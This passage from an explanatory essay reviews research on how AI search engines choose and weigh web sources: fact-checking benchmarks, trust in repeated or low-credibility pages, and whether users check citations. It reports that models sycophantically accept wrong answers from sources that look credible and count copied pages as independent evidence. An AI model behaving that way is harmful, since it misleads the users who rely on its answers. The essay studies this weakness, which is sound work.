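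The best ratings data is for news sites, and it mostly supports the opposing view that engines already choose decent sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) reports that 90–96% of the rated news sources AI search models cited were high quality, depending on the company. Grossman and colleagues also found that low-credibility sites were rare in the results for their political queries.

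Under the formula for $E$, such rare sites can have only a small effect on the average error rate. On the political queries, the share of sources with medium or low credibility was 4.4 percentage points higher for Gemini than for ordinary search. Even if those sources had an error rate 30 points higher than the others, Gemini's error rate would rise by only about 1.3 points. For AI Overviews, the increase would be about a quarter of a point.

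That is a fairly strong reply to worries about fake news, but a much weaker one to worries about commercial sources, because news made up only 9% of the citations in Yang's data. Ratings of news outlets can't show how accurate the shops, company blogs, clinics and forums in the rest of the pool are. Still, the pages an engine cites may be better than average for their type, since search engines are designed to rank better pages higher.

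### Web search versus curated summaries

The largest gains from better sources come from a test of political fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already judged. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they didn't have enough information.

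Each model worked either without outside help or with short summaries of PolitiFact's articles. A retrieval system searched a database of 24,451 articles and supplied summaries of the six that best matched the claim. The researchers also tested versions of some models that could search the web.

The scores below are macro F1 scores, which average the model's F1 scores for the six verdicts. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict to claims that deserved it. A perfect score is 1.

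| Model | No help | Web search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With the summaries, GPT-4o mini did about as well as the larger GPT-4o, although it had done much worse with web search. For these two models, supplying the right material apparently mattered more than using a bigger model. But the smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 3B, scored only 0.38 even with six summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not improve with search, but this result is less informative because the model gave links in only 14 of its answers and may hardly have used the search results.

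GPT-4o mini scored lower with both search and summaries than with summaries alone. Open web search may have brought in distracting pages, but OpenAI's search versions are separate models, so the search results may not be the cause.

The summaries made the task much easier than ordinary fact-checking because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which the model had to predict. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries included the one for that claim, so a model could usually score well by finding it and copying the verdict. The result strongly supports the first step of the argument, that answers follow their sources, but it doesn't compare one type of source with another.

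Web search could also reach PolitiFact, and GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Much of the gap between 0.76 and 0.92 may therefore come from failing to find that article, which could happen even in a pool with an excellent mix of source types.

When the database in this test didn't return the right summary, the models should usually have answered that they lacked information, but they often gave a verdict anyway. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting such gaps.

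A cleaner test would keep the model, instructions and questions the same, change only the kinds of site the model could use, and grade the answers against facts from other sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compares two ways of answering questions about Iceland's relations with the European Union. One draws on a University of Iceland collection, and the other searches the web with a list of preferred sites. Their instructions also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sources. The paper describes the result as a "coverage-trust trade-off". A small collection of vetted pages will leave some questions unanswered.

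### Can models discount weak sources?

If a model gives less weight to unreliable pages, a skewed pool may do little harm. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models do this by keeping a claim the same and changing only who made it.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a particular news site gave a figure for the answer, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites were real and varied in popularity and rated reliability.

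In nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers about as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. The overall correlation was slightly higher for popularity than for reliability (0.07 versus 0.03), but both were tiny.

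Part of the problem is that the models are only roughly accurate at identifying reliable sites. When the researchers had the models rate each site first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the combined ratings of experts and other assessors. The models also made limited use of their own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.46 with the size of the changes. Rating the sites first raised the correlation between the size of the changes and the sites' actual reliability to 0.09, which is still very low.

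The same data also partly support the opposing case. Newer and larger models were better at rejecting false claims, although they were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. When GPT-5's first answer was correct, it kept that answer 92% of the time after seeing a wrong figure, compared with 53% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that already has the right answer can reject a page's false claim without any information about the publisher.

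That protection is weakest when people most need a search. The models used outside claims best on the question sets they had already answered most accurately. A skewed pool therefore probably does the most harm on questions the model can't answer from memory, such as those about a new product or an obscure treatment.

The test differs from real web search because a user, not a search tool, reported each claim. But two of the models gave similar results when the researchers presented the claims as search results. A more important limitation is that all the sites were news outlets, so the test can't show whether models discount a shop's claims about its own products.

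Models respond more strongly to obvious signs of reliability. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models accepted the same wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. They were especially likely to accept a wrong answer that appeared to come from a lookup tool. Web pages don't come with a record of accuracy, but an engine's search results do arrive through a tool.

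Even with a stated record, models can give a bad source too much weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt included the choice of an imaginary predictor that was right with probability $p$ and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the predicted option being correct should be multiplied by

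$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/3} = \frac{3p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 80\%$, the prediction multiplies the odds of the predicted option by 12. At 25%, it multiplies them by 1, so it carries no information, and at 0% it rules that option out. Yet both models moved substantially towards the predicted option at 25% and even at 0%.

Asking a model to judge its sources may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a small trial in which gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

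### When several sources agree

A model could also avoid errors without knowing which publishers are reliable, by comparing pages and following the majority. Suppose three independent sources are each right 80% of the time and a question has only two possible answers. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If three sources are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, so comparing them cuts the error rate by about half. But if the sources are copies of one another, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

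Full agreement is even more misleading. Three independent sources all agree on the right answer 51.2% of the time and on the wrong one 0.8% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. Three copies always agree but are right only 80% of the time. A reader can't tell from the agreement alone whether the pages are independent or copies.

In the weedy lawn example, the three pages might come from shops that all copied the manufacturer's claim that a weed killer is harmless to dogs. An answer that links to all three appears well supported, and an audit would count three different publishers. AI-written pages could add to the problem if they restate what other pages already claim.

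In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models handle copies. They gave 13 models two tables with conflicting facts, such as different nationalities for the same person. The people, buildings and organisations in the tables were invented, so the models couldn't rely on memory. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

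Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. Recognising that a civil registry is more official than an anonymous account is easier than ranking 132 news sites, which may explain the apparent conflict with the near-zero correlations that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. The models in both experiments gave extra weight to popular sources.

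Repetition was enough to reverse the preference for government. The researchers set one table from a government agency against two tables with the conflicting fact from social media:

| Social media evidence | Average shift in probability | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Same user, identical table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users, identical table shown twice | 34 points | Social media |
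| Two users named above a single table | 6 points | Government |

A repeated report of a fact is new evidence only if it comes independently from another user. The models weighed reports in nearly the opposite way, responding strongly to a repeated table from one user and only weakly to a second user's name without a repeated table. In effect, they treated the three copies in the lawn example as three sources.

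Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't remove it. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repeated tables. When they also told it to consider credibility, the effect fell from 33 points before training to 7.

The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, and all of them had to choose an answer without reasoning first. A commercial answer engine may be more careful and could remove identical pages before the model reads them. Pages from shops that reword the manufacturer's description would be harder to filter out.

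None of these tests included sellers as a source type. The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues' shopping experiments, in which models often chose a worse product because it came from a favoured shop. This doesn't suggest models are especially wary of commercial sources.

### Do readers correct for the skew?

Readers who notice that an answer relies on sellers could ignore its advice or look elsewhere. The best data on what readers favour comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a website where people could ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and vote for the better one. The site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

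The researchers estimated which features of an answer went with winning. In their model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[\theta_A-\theta_B+\beta^{\top}(z_A-z_B)\right]}},$$

where $\theta$ is the general strength of the AI model behind each answer and $z$ lists the answer's features on a common scale. A positive coefficient in $\beta$ means that answers with more of a feature tended to win.

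Voters tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.33) and answers with more citations (0.21). For about 800 conversations, the researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported the statements next to them. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no clear effect. Voters apparently rewarded answers for having links and seldom checked the links.

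The kinds of site cited had smaller effects. Answers did slightly better if they cited technology sites (0.07), community platforms such as Substack (0.06) or social media (0.06), and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia (−0.07). The preference against Wikipedia may be reasonable, because when the researchers read some of the losing answers, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for one about recent events. In the same data, Yang found no significant link between the quality of the cited news sites and users' votes.

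These are correlations, so something else about the answers could explain them. For example, a model that gives many links may also write better answers. And a voter who picks an answer as more useful doesn't necessarily believe it.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured trust directly in a randomised experiment with 4,927 participants, representative of American adults. The participants saw answers to nine questions, mostly on policy topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. People trusted the same information less when it was labelled as AI search than as ordinary search, so they don't accept AI answers uncritically.

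Adding reference links to the AI answers raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. Links clearly increased trust in answers about inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police, but not in answers about the other six topics, including gun control, vaccines and climate change. They had a larger effect on people without a college degree.

The experiment varied whether the links were valid but not what kinds of site they led to. A reader may have to click on a link to discover that it is invalid, but can sometimes recognise a shop from its name. Readers might therefore be better at spotting a list of sellers than a list of invalid links, particularly when they are shopping and expect to see sellers.
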